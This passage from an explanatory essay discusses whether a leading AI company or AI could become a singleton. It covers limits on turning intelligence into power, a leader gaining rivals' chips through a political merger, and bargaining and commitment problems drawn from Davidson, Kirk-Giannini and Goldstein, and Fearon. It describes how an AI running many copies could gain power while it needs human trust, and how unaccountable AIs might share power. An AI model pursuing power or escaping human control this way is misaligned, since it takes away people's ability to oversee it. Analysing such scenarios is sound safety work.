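- A cyberattack on a rival's training runs might take days or weeks. It could delay the rival without giving the leader any territory or political authority.
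- Buying up chips or hiring away a rival's staff requires a lot of money. The leader would first have to earn or borrow it, while its rivals sold AI of their own.
- Winning political power usually takes years because elections are infrequent. But governments can act much faster in a crisis, and Davidson's opponent pointed to how much had changed in American politics within a year of Donald Trump's return to office.
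- Building new weapons takes materials, factories and tests. AI can shorten the design work, but it may still have to wait for the results.

Intelligence may not turn quickly into power. The most intelligent people are rarely the most powerful, because power also depends on money, allies and reputation. An AI might be less limited by this, since it could run thousands of copies of itself and be good at persuasion, engineering and finance at the same time. But it would still need people to trust it, at least until it had machines that could operate without people.

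The company would also need information that thinking alone can't provide. Davidson's first estimate assumed that robots improve mainly through the experience of building them. The rest of the world would build more robots, so it would overtake the company's technology soon after getting similar AI. He later accepted that a more intelligent AI might learn more from each robot it built. How long the leader needs to stay ahead depends heavily on how much more it would learn, which is uncertain.

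### Singletons formed by agreement

Rivals might also join the leader without a fight. Davidson's opponent imagined the leading American AI company using politics to get its domestic rivals' chips, by calling for all of them to combine their computing power in one project so that they could go faster and beat China. The fine print might put the leading company's managers in charge, or let its AI use most of the chips because it was the most capable. If the leader had 40% of the country's computing power and three rivals had 20% each, it could gain control of the other 60% this way. Such a merger would remove the domestic rivals best placed to catch up, though competition between countries would continue.

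Two states, or two AIs that answer to nobody, could also agree to share power. War destroys resources, so both sides can usually do better by making a deal. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of everything and the leader has a 60% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 48% of the total to the leader and 32% to the follower, so both should prefer a 60–40 split.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such a deal would last. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who showed why rational opponents may still fight. Each side can gain by lying about its strength, and neither may be able to trust the other to keep its word. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90% a year later, fighting becomes worth 72% to it, and it has a reason to break the deal. The follower can predict this and may refuse to give up anything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that the leader might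 keep its word if it gained enough from trade, which would make the outcome multipolar.

A coalition that tried to outgrow everyone else would risk splitting, because some of its members could try to outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might never join the first group. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the group together, or AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. The risk is lower for a single country, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

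Members of a coalition could enforce their agreement by creating a body strong enough to punish anyone who broke it. If that body could overrule every member, and no outsider could challenge it, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If members could still leave and defend themselves, the world would remain multipolar, but the agreement would be easier to break.

Rivals have more reason to accept such a body while neither knows who is ahead. A leader that expects to win within months has little reason to give up its independence, and a follower that is about to lose has little to offer. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, uncertainty about who is ahead also makes each side less likely to attack, which could give them time to negotiate.
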